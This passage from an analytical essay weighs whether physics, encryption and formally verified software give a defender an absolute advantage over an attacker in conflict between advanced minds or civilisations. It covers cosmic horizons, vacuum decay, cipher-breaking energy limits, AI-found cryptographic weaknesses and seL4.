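The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. If a galaxy is far enough away, light sent towards it now will never arrive, because the remaining gap grows too quickly. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this limit at 16.5 billion light-years, measured by where galaxies are today. Nothing that sets out now can ever cross between the Earth and a galaxy beyond the limit, in either direction.

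Less than 5 per cent of observable galaxies lie within the limit, and about three more pass beyond it each year. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside. Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light-years away recede faster than light, but that alone doesn't make them safe. Light can still reach those somewhat beyond that distance, because the expansion carries the light along too.

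A mind beyond the limit is completely safe from any attack launched from now on, though an older attack could still be on its way. The safe distance is shorter for projectiles. Expansion slows a coasting object relative to the galaxies it passes, so in the cosmological model that Ord uses, a projectile launched at 90 per cent of the speed of light would never get beyond galaxies now about 10 billion light-years away. At half the speed of light, the limit is about 4 billion light-years.

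Retaliation can reach only half as far as an attack. Ord calculates that a signal can make a round trip only if its destination is within about 8 billion light-years, half the farthest distance a signal sent today can ever reach. A laser fired today could therefore hit a mind 12 billion light-years away. The victim could never strike back after the beam arrived, and the attacker would never learn whether it had hit anything.

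Cosmic expansion separates only systems that gravity doesn't hold together, so it doesn't protect minds in the same group of galaxies from each other. The Milky Way and Andromeda both belong to the Local Group, a gravitationally bound group of about 55 galaxies, so the two civilisations in Millidge's war would stay within range of each other however long they waited. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years expansion will have cut the Local Group off from every other group. Minds in different groups will then be perfectly safe from one another.

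Ord's limits assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the acceleration stopped, the protection might disappear.

### Flight and armour

A defender within range could try to outrun an attack. Suppose a ship accelerates for ever at 1 g, the acceleration of a falling object on Earth. It never quite reaches the speed of light, so a light pulse that leaves alongside it pulls ahead, but never by more than c²/a, where c is the speed of light and a is the acceleration. At 1 g this distance is 0.97 light-years. No light pulse, and therefore no weapon, that starts farther behind the ship than that can ever catch it.

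The ship would need an endless supply of fuel. Even the best possible rocket, which turns all its fuel into light and sends it out backwards, needs e (about 2.7) times as much starting mass for every extra 0.97 years of acceleration on the ship's clock. A ship that ends with a mass of one kilogram must start with about 30 tonnes to accelerate for ten years, the mass of the Sun for 68 years, and more than the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe for 120 years.

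Once the engine stops, the light slowly catches up. After a ten-year burn, a pulse that started two light-years behind the ship would take nearly half a billion years to reach it. Flight could therefore protect a small ship for a very long time, but the mind would have to abandon its stars and factories and would lose its lead if it stopped to build new ones.

Armour gives only a relative advantage, because the energy needed to destroy it grows roughly in proportion to its mass. If destroying carbon takes 60 million joules per kilogram, a carbon shell as heavy as the Earth could absorb the Sun's entire output for about 11 days, ignoring the shell's gravity. No bombardment can break a black hole, since anything that hits it makes it bigger. But a black hole stops things from leaving, not from entering, so an attacker could drop weapons onto any mind that sheltered inside.

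### What vacuum decay would do

In physics, a vacuum is the state of space in which the fields that fill the universe have settled at their resting values. One of these, the Higgs field, gives elementary particles their mass. A field can settle into a dip in energy that isn't the deepest one, like a ball resting in a hollow above a valley. Such a vacuum is metastable, which means it survives small disturbances, but a large enough one would push the field over the barrier into the deeper state, the true vacuum.

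Vacuum decay would start with a bubble of true vacuum. Making a bubble of radius R takes 4πR²σ of energy, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area, and releases (4/3)πR³ε, where ε is the energy released per unit volume. A small bubble shrinks and vanishes because growing would take more energy than it releases. Once R exceeds 2σ/ε, growing releases more energy than the wall needs, and the bubble expands by itself. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on whether anyone could set off this process, compares it to gas bubbles forming in a fizzy drink.

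The released energy would accelerate the wall to nearly the speed of light. In the simplest model, the wall moves like the ship that accelerates for ever, so light emitted when the bubble formed never gets further ahead of the wall than the bubble's starting radius, which is far smaller than an atom. The victim would get no usable warning, and chemistry as we know it would be impossible behind the wall. Unlike the ship, the wall needs no fuel, because the space it crosses supplies more energy. Gravity wouldn't stop the expansion either, according to *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023). A black hole could form inside the bubble, but the wall would keep moving outward.

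Neither dispersal nor armour would protect against vacuum decay, so an attacker that could trigger it would have an absolute advantage over everyone within reach. But the decay could not cross the cosmic limit, and some settlers closer in might also escape if they had a head start. If they left a million years before the bubble formed, they would have to average more than 99.99 per cent of the speed of light to stay ahead of it for ever. In the model of such an expansion in *Destroying the universe*, almost everything is lost unless the settlers are fast enough for galaxies at the frontier to survive.

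### Whether the vacuum is metastable

Whether the vacuum is stable depends heavily on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, say a stable vacuum requires a top mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. (A GeV is a unit of energy, and a proton's mass is equivalent to about one.) One method of measurement gives 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is about one standard error above the limit when the uncertainties in the measurement and the limit are combined. Another, which fits simulated collisions to real ones, gives 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, about two standard errors above the limit.

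*Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) reports larger gaps for the same two measurements, 1.9 and 5.1 standard errors. These figures imply a limit nearer 171.1 GeV and account only for the error in the measured mass. The measurements therefore favour a metastable vacuum, but *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that they can't yet rule out a stable one.

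Both conclusions also assume that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, holds at energies nearly a million times those reached by the largest collider. Undiscovered particles could change the answer. If the vacuum is metastable, the calculations suggest it would last far longer than the present age of the universe unless something disturbed it.

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists for their views, and 20 replied. Their average probability that the vacuum is metastable was 45.6 per cent, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven gave 70 to 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, and many of them doubted that the model holds at the energies involved. Six chose 50 per cent, often to say that nobody can know.

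The survey also asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Of the 20 replies, eleven were zero and five were 90 per cent or more. The reported average of 18.8 per cent doesn't fit those counts, since the five high answers alone would bring it to at least 22.5 per cent. The split is more informative than the average. Those who gave high probabilities argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything physics permits, while four of those who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would already have happened.

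### Whether anyone could trigger it

Strumia calculates that the smallest self-sustaining bubble needs only about 500 joules, roughly what an electric kettle uses in a quarter of a second. But the energy is hard to arrange, because it must take the form of about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles of the Higgs field, overlapping in a region far smaller than a proton. Two colliding particles, however energetic, have an exponentially small chance of producing that arrangement. A collision between many particles tends to make a fireball, and heat strengthens the barrier that keeps the vacuum in place.

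Strumia's work also weakens the argument that if collisions could trigger vacuum decay, they would already have done so. He estimates that pairs of cosmic rays have collided at around the relevant energies, so two-particle collisions look safe. But 1,000 particles have never collided at once at such energies in nature. The universe's survival is therefore weak evidence that a machine designed to make them do so would be safe.

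He sketches two such machines and calls both unrealistic. The first would use a huge number of colliders to produce Higgs bosons and focus them on one point. Even at a billion GeV, a Higgs boson travels less than half a micrometre before it decays, so every collision would have to happen within that distance of the target.

The second would fire about 20 million electrons at one point, all spinning in the same direction relative to their motion. Together they would carry about as much energy as five litres of petrol, but each would need about 7 million times the energy of a proton in the Large Hadron Collider. In Strumia's simulation, a strong enough stream starts a growing bubble, but a slightly weaker one does not. He chose favourable conditions and says a full calculation is still needed.

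*Destroying the universe* treats arranging Higgs bosons to trigger vacuum decay as close to impossible, even for a civilisation that controls a galaxy. Tiny black holes might offer another route, but physicists disagree about whether they would speed up decay. Making one by collision with existing methods would require an accelerator nearly as long as the radius of the Milky Way. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay by any route at about 25 per cent, and more than half of that comes from guesses about quantum gravity, which has no established theory.

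### Other chain reactions

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), by Jordan Stone, who led the survey, lists other ways to destroy a galactic civilisation. One is strange matter, a hypothetical material made of quarks that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone gives it a 20 per cent chance of being possible. Because it would spread by contact, wide gaps between habitats would slow it, and a defender could try to push it away or contain it.

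Self-replicating machines are much less speculative, but a defender can find and destroy them while there are still only a few. Stone also mentions detonating the heavy hydrogen in a giant planet. This idea is highly speculative, and the explosion would threaten one planetary system at most.

Supernovae happen naturally, but nobody has shown how to cause one. The Sun is too light to explode as a supernova. An attacker might instead add matter to a white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, or crash two white dwarfs together. The explosion would release about 10⁴⁴ joules. Even if all that energy arrived at once, a habitat 10 light-years away would receive less than a billion joules per square metre. The carbon wall considered earlier, with 10 tonnes behind each square metre, could absorb nearly 700 times as much. One supernova doesn't set off the next star, so the attacker would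 have to repeat the work for each target.

### Whether a settled galaxy could survive

Stone argues that spreading through a galaxy makes its destruction almost certain if a weapon like vacuum decay exists. Suppose each settled star system has an independent chance p per century of setting one off. The chance that at least one of N systems does so in a given century is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. The cumulative chance also approaches 1 as more centuries pass.

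Ord replied by using a model to weigh this danger against the safety of having backups. He supposed that each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle dead planets, so civilisation ends only if every planet dies in the same century.

| Settled planets | Chance per century that civilisation ends |
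|---|---|
| 1 | about 10% |
| 2 | about 1% |
| 6 | about 7 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |

The numbers are arbitrary, as Ord says, but they show how dispersal can first reduce the danger and then increase it. He suggests preventing most settlements from ever acquiring such weapons.

Lukas Finnveden answered that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them. He also corrected Stone's use of the survey. Stone had given vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible, but that figure was about whether the vacuum is metastable, and the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger decay. Finnveden leans towards thinking that defence has the advantage in space, and vacuum decay is his main worry. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the listed disasters either can be defended against or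 depend on shaky physics. Another pointed out that probes leaving in opposite directions at close to light speed might put some survivors permanently out of reach.

Stone claimed that "offence will always win" once technology and resources reach their limits. In a later post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, he expects physics to favour defence between civilisations in space. His estimate of the probability that galaxy-ending weapons are real varies between 20 and 70 per cent. He still sees no defence against vacuum decay except fleeing. He suggests limiting the resources any civilisation may own so that none has enough to trigger it, but this would fail if triggering it took few resources.

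The cumulative argument is weaker with only two decision-makers. It becomes stronger again if each mind scatters copies of itself across a galaxy and the copies come to want different things. Dispersal protects a mind from lasers, but in this case it would also increase the number of agents able to destroy everything.

### Weapons that destroy the prize

A mind that wants matter and energy gains nothing from turning them into true vacuum, especially if the bubble kills it too. However, Strumia speculates that intense beams or a very hot surrounding gas might hold a bubble in place, so that its owner could use vacuum decay as a power source. The pressure required would be enormous, and he considers control impossible for some possible values of the energy released.

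An uncontrolled bubble could be very useful as a threat. Suppose two minds each own resources worth 50, and one could certainly seize the other's share by ordinary means. If the victim would trigger decay with probability q, the attacker can expect 100(1 − q) from attacking and 50 from peace, so attacking is worse whenever q is above one half. A single hidden trigger could therefore protect a mind that had lost every other weapon, provided the attacker believed the mind would use it. The same trigger could also be used for blackmail, although two technologically mature minds would presumably both have one.

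Deterrence would not work on a mind that wanted the destruction itself. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be to end suffering on an enormous scale. Such a mind would be far more dangerous than one that wanted territory, because it would not need to survive or keep anything.

The unbeatable defence that known physics offers mainly protects minds that are already out of reach. The unbeatable attack, triggering vacuum decay, might destroy everyone within reach, but it may be impossible. Two minds that want each other's resources and share a galaxy, or a gravitationally bound group of galaxies, have neither, so any advantage either has in physical space will be relative unless someone finds a way to trigger vacuum decay.

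## Whether encryption gives defence an absolute advantage

In physical space, a defender within an attacker's reach can make an attack require enormous resources, but can never make it impossible. Encryption may offer more protection. With very little work, a defender can scramble a message so that reading it by trial and error would take more energy than a galaxy gives off in billions of years. No amount of energy or intelligence can break one method of encryption.

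### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can recover it. The key is a secret number, written as a string of bits (zeros and ones). A cipher is meant to protect the message even if the attacker knows how the cipher works, as long as it doesn't know the key.

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one key. The most widely used symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. In public-key encryption, each party publishes one key for scrambling messages and keeps a second, linked key for unscrambling them, so two people who have never met can exchange secrets.

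A digital signature also uses a linked pair of keys. The owner uses the private key to compute a number from the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the number came from the owner and that nobody has since changed the message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a web browser, which checks a signature to make sure it has reached the genuine website.

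A mind with copies on many machines would need encryption to keep its opponent from reading the copies' messages, and signatures to keep the opponent from sending them false orders.

An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try every key, in what is called a brute-force search. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search while adding very little to the defender's work. AES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, 10 with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes 40 per cent more rounds and multiplies the attacker's search by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Exponential growth of this kind can make the defender's advantage practically absolute.

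### The energy needed to try every key

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, this is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. An ordinary computer must overwrite at least one bit for each key it counts through, so counting through all 2²⁵⁶ values of a 256-bit key takes at least about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. A large galaxy emits about 10³⁷ watts of starlight, which would supply that much energy in roughly ten billion years.

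| Key length | Minimum energy to count through the keys at 2.7 K | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 9 × 10¹⁵ J | a two-megaton bomb |
| 192 bits | 1.6 × 10³⁵ J | the Sun's output for 13 years |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10⁵⁴ J | a galaxy's starlight for ten billion years |
| 320 bits | 5.5 × 10⁷³ J | thousands of times the energy in all the ordinary matter of the observable universe |

These figures leave out the energy needed to test each key. Even if testing took a million times as much energy as counting, the Sun would emit enough in 23 microseconds to search every 128-bit key. A key length that is adequate for people today could therefore be far too short against a mind that can use a star's whole output. Using a computer a billion times colder would save the attacker only as much energy as shortening the key by 30 bits.

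More importantly, Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can, in principle, do any calculation without erasing anything along the way. Such a reversible computer could use far less energy, particularly if it ran slowly, so the attacker would run out of time or matter instead of energy.

Suppose an attacker rebuilds the Sun's roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms into reversible computers of a million atoms each, and each computer tests a billion keys a second without giving off any heat. Trying every 256-bit key would take nearly 4 billion years. A hundred billion Suns' worth of these computers would finish in about two weeks, plus the time the answer took to cross the galaxy. These assumptions are extremely generous to the attacker, but they show that the energy calculation alone doesn't put a 256-bit key beyond all reachable resources.

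Quantum computers offer another way to search for a key. In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches N possibilities in roughly √N steps, so finding a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Adding machines speeds this up slowly, because a hundred machines finish only ten times as fast as one. At a billion steps a second, one machine would need about 10²² years, 10²⁴ machines would need about ten billion years, and 10⁴⁰ machines would need about a century.

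The defender can counter all of this by doubling the key to 512 bits. Grover's search then takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps again, while the defender's work perhaps doubles. But a longer key protects only the messages sent with it, and an attacker can record encrypted messages today and search for their keys later. Since a technologically mature mind may have secrets worth keeping for millions of years, it would be wise to start with keys that look much too long.

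### Secrecy that needs no unproven assumption

All these calculations assume that the attacker has no shortcut. The security of the one-time pad doesn't depend on that assumption. The two parties share a pad, which is a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender adds one pad bit to each message bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and the receiver adds the same pad bits again to recover the message. They use each pad bit once and then destroy it.

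Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof in 1949 that the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never reused, gives perfect secrecy. If the scrambled text is six letters long, one key turns it into ATTACK, another turns it into RETIRE, and every other six-letter message has its own key too. All the keys are equally likely, so an attacker who tries them all ends up with every possible message and no way to choose between them. The defender therefore has an absolute advantage in protecting the content of a message.

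Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message. If the parties reuse a pad, the attacker can add together two messages scrambled with it, which cancels the pad and leaves a mixture of the two originals.

People seldom use one-time pads because carrying long keys is a nuisance, but a mature mind could manage it. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At one random bit per thousand atoms, a kilogram of pad could encrypt a trillion bits a second for about 1,600 years. Two copies of the mind could each take an identical block before they separated. They would have to guard the blocks, and would need a courier or another method when the bits ran out.

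A one-time pad doesn't stop tampering by itself, since flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted message. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter showed in 1981 how to detect this with a short tag computed from the message and a secret key used only once. However much computing power attackers have, they can do no better than guess the tag. With 256-bit tags, an attacker who sent a trillion forgeries a second for ten billion years would have about a 3 in 10⁴⁸ chance of getting even one accepted.

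Quantum key distribution lets two parties share a key without a courier and detect eavesdropping, because measuring an unknown quantum state generally disturbs it. In the 1984 scheme of Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard, the sender encodes random bits in single photons, switching at random between two incompatible encodings. The receiver guesses which encoding to measure, and the two keep only the bits for which their choices matched. An eavesdropper has to guess as well. If it measures every photon and sends on a replacement, about a quarter of the bits they keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of those bits, the eavesdropper has roughly one chance in 3 trillion of going unnoticed.

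The proof assumes ideal equipment. In 2010 researchers shone bright light into the detectors of two commercial systems and took control of them, which let an eavesdropper learn the whole key without causing the expected errors. Newer schemes test the devices' behaviour instead of trusting their design, but they still assume that the devices don't leak the key. The parties also need a short shared key or a signature at the start to prevent an attacker from posing as one of them. A mind that can ship kilograms of stored random bits would probably use quantum key distribution only as a supplement.

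### If one-way functions did not exist

Ordinary encryption depends on one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do and infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. But nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One-way functions cannot exist if the answer is yes (P = NP), and they might not exist even if it is no, because a problem can be hard in rare cases and easy in the cases that a cipher produces.

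In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might live in.

| World | What is true there | What the defender can use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Problems with easily checked solutions are easy to solve | One-time pads and quantum key distribution |
| Heuristica | Some of these problems are hard, but hard cases are rare and difficult to find | The same |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are common, but nobody can produce one along with its solution | The same |
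| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Also symmetric ciphers with short keys, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Everything above, and secret talks between strangers |

Most cryptographers assume that we live in Cryptomania. For two hostile minds, Minicrypt would be almost as good, because each mind mainly needs to talk to its own copies and can give them shared keys when it builds them. Public-key encryption matters more for trade and alliances with others.

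The defender would lose far more in the first three worlds, although how much depends on the speed of the attack. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out that if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would still depend on how efficiently the problems could be solved. Suppose the best attack on an n-bit key took n¹⁰ steps. Breaking a 256-bit key would take about 10²⁴ steps, which a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in two weeks. A million-bit key would take 10⁶⁰ steps. The defender could still protect itself with enormous keys, but its advantage would be relative, and an attacker with far more computing power would win. Only one-time pads and similar schemes would still give the defender an absolute advantage.

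### Whether new mathematics would break today's ciphers

A superintelligent mathematician would probably find public-key encryption easier to break than symmetric ciphers. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains why. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical object that is easy to calculate with in one direction but hard to reverse unless you hold a secret. People have found only a handful of suitable objects, and their neat structure gives an attacker something to work on. The designers of a symmetric cipher can make it as messy as they like, which makes it harder to attack.

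In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would break RSA, the best-known public-key system, on a large quantum computer, although nobody has yet built one big enough. NIST later began looking for replacements. One candidate, SIKE, relied on the difficulty of a problem about curves that cryptographers had studied for roughly a decade. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover a SIKE key in about an hour on an ordinary computer. By contrast, nobody has published a practical attack on the full AES cipher, which has been in use since 2001.

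AI has recently become good enough to add to this evidence. HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. The resulting attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, estimates that the attack lowers the security of a larger version from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, and possibly 81. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme. The attack used tools that experts already had, so other schemes may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had the patience to find.

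The same model made much less progress against AES. It sped up an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, which is equivalent to shortening the key by less than ten bits. The attack still takes 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

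But the model made faster progress on a less studied symmetric cipher, LEA. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds required 2⁸⁶ operations, and Anthropic reports a new one that runs on a desktop computer in under an hour. The full cipher remains unbroken, but its security margin is smaller than its designers had reason to expect.

A deeper result followed on 30 November 2026. An unreleased version of Claude found a quantum attack that uses the extra algebraic structure in the lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main replacements for RSA. These lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the extra structure keeps the keys short. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had warned about relying on this structure and quoted the designers' statement that the best known attacks did not use it.

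The number of steps the attack needs for a problem of size n grows roughly like n to the power log n, while for earlier attacks it grew exponentially. Ignoring constants, a problem of size 1,000 would take 10³⁰ steps instead of 10³⁰¹. But the constants matter a great deal at practical sizes. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work before publication, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard keys. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The new attack also doesn't work on lattices without the extra structure.

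People still need to check the proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a computer has verified them, but only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers' claims. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in ACS, *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*). That seems right, since CIRG expects others to improve the attack and nobody knows by how much.

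On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles with n yes-or-no unknowns must grow exponentially with n in the worst case. A cryptographer can write the search for a key as such a puzzle, with the key's bits among the unknowns, so a fast general method for solving these puzzles would break ciphers. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, Impagliazzo is reviewing the proof with Ryan Williams and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped him formulate the hypothesis. CIRG's assessment refers to the refutation as a fact and mentions attacks building on it that are slightly faster against structured lattices.

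Even if OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is correct, it doesn't show that P = NP, and its method is useless for any puzzle small enough to physically exist. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the method does no better than trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ unknowns and clauses. The result is still a warning, because researchers had confidently based hundreds of other results on the hypothesis, apparently wrongly.

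A superintelligent mathematician would therefore probably break some of today's public-key schemes. AES with a 256-bit key looks much safer, but 25 years of human effort and a few months of AI effort are weak evidence about what a far more capable mind could do.

In a contest between equals, the defender could design its own ciphers instead of relying on today's, attack them for millennia and keep the ones that survived. It could also encrypt each message with several unrelated ciphers in turn, using separate keys, so that the attacker had to break them all. If each of five ciphers had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing an undiscovered shortcut for breaking it, the chance that all five did would be one in 100,000. That figure would not hold if the ciphers shared a flaw. For example, a fast enough method for solving every problem with easily checked solutions would break all five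 at once.

The defender doesn't need to be the better mathematician, however. Leonid Levin described a particular function that must be one-way if any one-way function exists. If one does, a defender could build a secure cipher from Levin's function without knowing which simpler functions are safe, although the function is far too inefficient for practical use. Whether encryption gives defence a practically absolute advantage therefore depends mainly on mathematical facts that neither mind can change.

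### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption protects a message only while it is scrambled. The machines at each end have to hold the key and, usually, the readable text, so an attacker who takes over either machine can read the messages. A flaw in the program that handles the messages or a leak from the hardware could be enough to expose them.

The attacker can also cut communication without knowing the key, by jamming a radio link or destroying a relay station. For a mind whose copies depend on one another, losing contact may be worse than being overheard. Extra routes help, but keeping them open is again a physical contest, which encryption was supposed to avoid.

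Encryption also does not hide the defender's location. An observer can see where signals come from, how long they last and when they become more frequent, and might work out which habitat is a headquarters. The defender can disguise this pattern by sending meaningless traffic all the time, but its machines still give off heat. An attacker that only wants to destroy a target could use that heat to find it, without decrypting any messages.

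In his footnote on software, Millidge writes that cyber conflict between fully advanced AI civilisations feels "fully defense-dominant" in the long run. His one reason is that the mathematics of cryptography has so far heavily favoured the defender when the sides are evenly matched.

That reason is very strong for communication between a mind's own copies. One-time pads and one-time tags protect the content of messages and expose forgeries even if no one-way functions exist. In Millidge's war, a civilisation could also ignore every message that lacks a valid tag, since it has no need to talk to the enemy's galaxy. An outsider's messages could then reach only the programs that receive signals and check tags.

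But cyber conflict includes more than reading and forging messages. A mind that trades, negotiates or studies its surroundings has to process data that its opponent may have chosen, and a valid signature shows who sent a message, not whether it is safe to open. Millidge's word "fully" is therefore justified only if programs also handle hostile data correctly every time, which cryptography can't ensure.

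## Whether software can be made free of exploitable flaws

The argument that a mind can safely process data from its opponent has four premises. First, a distant attacker can only send data. Second, a program's code determines what it does with that data. Third, the code contains finitely many flaws, or its author can prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. Fourth, a superintelligent defender has the resources to find those flaws or produce the proof.

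The premise that the attacker can only send data is true by definition in software conflict, although some messages can also exploit hardware faults. The other premises need testing.

### How a proof covers every message

Testing alone can't show that a program is safe. A message of 1,000 bytes can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸ different forms, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

A proof covers them all by using an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold. Suppose a program copies each message into a space that holds 100 bytes, and the invariant is that it never writes outside that space. The engineer proves that the invariant holds when the program starts, and that if it holds before a message arrives, it still holds afterwards, whatever the message contains. It therefore holds after the first message, after the second, and after every later one.

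This proof works only if the program rejects any message longer than 100 bytes. Otherwise, a 150-byte message would overwrite the next 50 bytes of memory, which may hold something the attacker wants to change. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. Once the program checks the length correctly, even a superintelligent attacker can't cause this overflow, because every message that passes the check fits in the space set aside for it.

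### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known program with a proof of this kind is seL4, the operating-system core, or kernel, that Miller cites. It does only the jobs every other program depends on, such as deciding which program may use which memory. A flaw in it could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

Its developers, an Australian research group called Trustworthy Systems, wrote 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out the processor's instructions. By 2009 they had proved 7,500 of the lines of C correct. The proof took 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line proved. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Roughly 12 of those went into proving the kernel, and much of the rest went into new tools.

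The 2009 proof shows that the C code does what a formal specification allows and nothing more. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, researchers have since proved, for some versions, that the machine code also matches the C. Processors run the machine code, so a faulty translation from C could bring flaws back in. Researchers have also proved that one program running on seL4 can't change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission. The proofs now run to 1.3 million lines, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet*.

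In more than 15 years of use, nobody has found a case where seL4's verified code departs from its specification. In that time, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This contrast is better evidence than the clean record alone, because both kinds of code come from the same carefully written project. A recent audit fits the same pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of issues that the developers fixed in version 17.0.0. The fixes were to unverified versions of the kernel and to code outside the scope of the proofs.

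The proofs also rest on assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that devices that can write directly to memory do not misbehave. The proof of secrecy leaves out timing, although one program can sometimes work out what another is doing from how long its own memory accesses take. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work, still unfinished in June, towards a proof against such leaks.

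The foundation thinks researchers could in theory remove all of these particular assumptions. But it accepts that some assumption about the physical world will always remain, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory even if the software has been proved correct.

### Giving each component only the access it needs

A perfect kernel doesn't help much if the other programs on the machine are unrestricted. Miller's approach gives each component only the access it needs. On an ordinary computer, a program that edits one document can usually read and delete all of its user's files, so a flaw in the editor exposes them all. In Miller's design, the user gives the editor a token, called a capability, that identifies the one document and carries the right to use it. A program without a capability for a file can't access it.

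seL4 uses capabilities too. As *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains, its proofs show that, in a suitably configured system, no component can ever gain more access than the system's policy allows.

Suppose a system has 100 components, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If every component can reach the mind's secret keys, the chance that at least one lets the attacker in is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If only three components can reach the keys, the chance falls to 27 per cent. The defender can then concentrate its proofs on those three and leave the other 97 as they are.

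An attacker who takes over a component with limited access can still abuse the access it legitimately has. An attacker who controls the editor, for example, can ruin the document or fill it with data meant to trick the next program that reads it. The three trusted components therefore have to treat everything they receive from the other 97 as hostile.

### The helicopter test

In 2013 professional hackers broke into the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. They were working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme was set up to find out whether formal proof could protect real vehicles.

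The researchers began with a hobbyist's quadcopter. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software on its mission computer into partitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes the kind of attack that made the partitions important. Hackers entered a conventional quadcopter through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its radio commands and flew it back to their own base. The HACMS version withstood professional hackers at the DEF CON conference.

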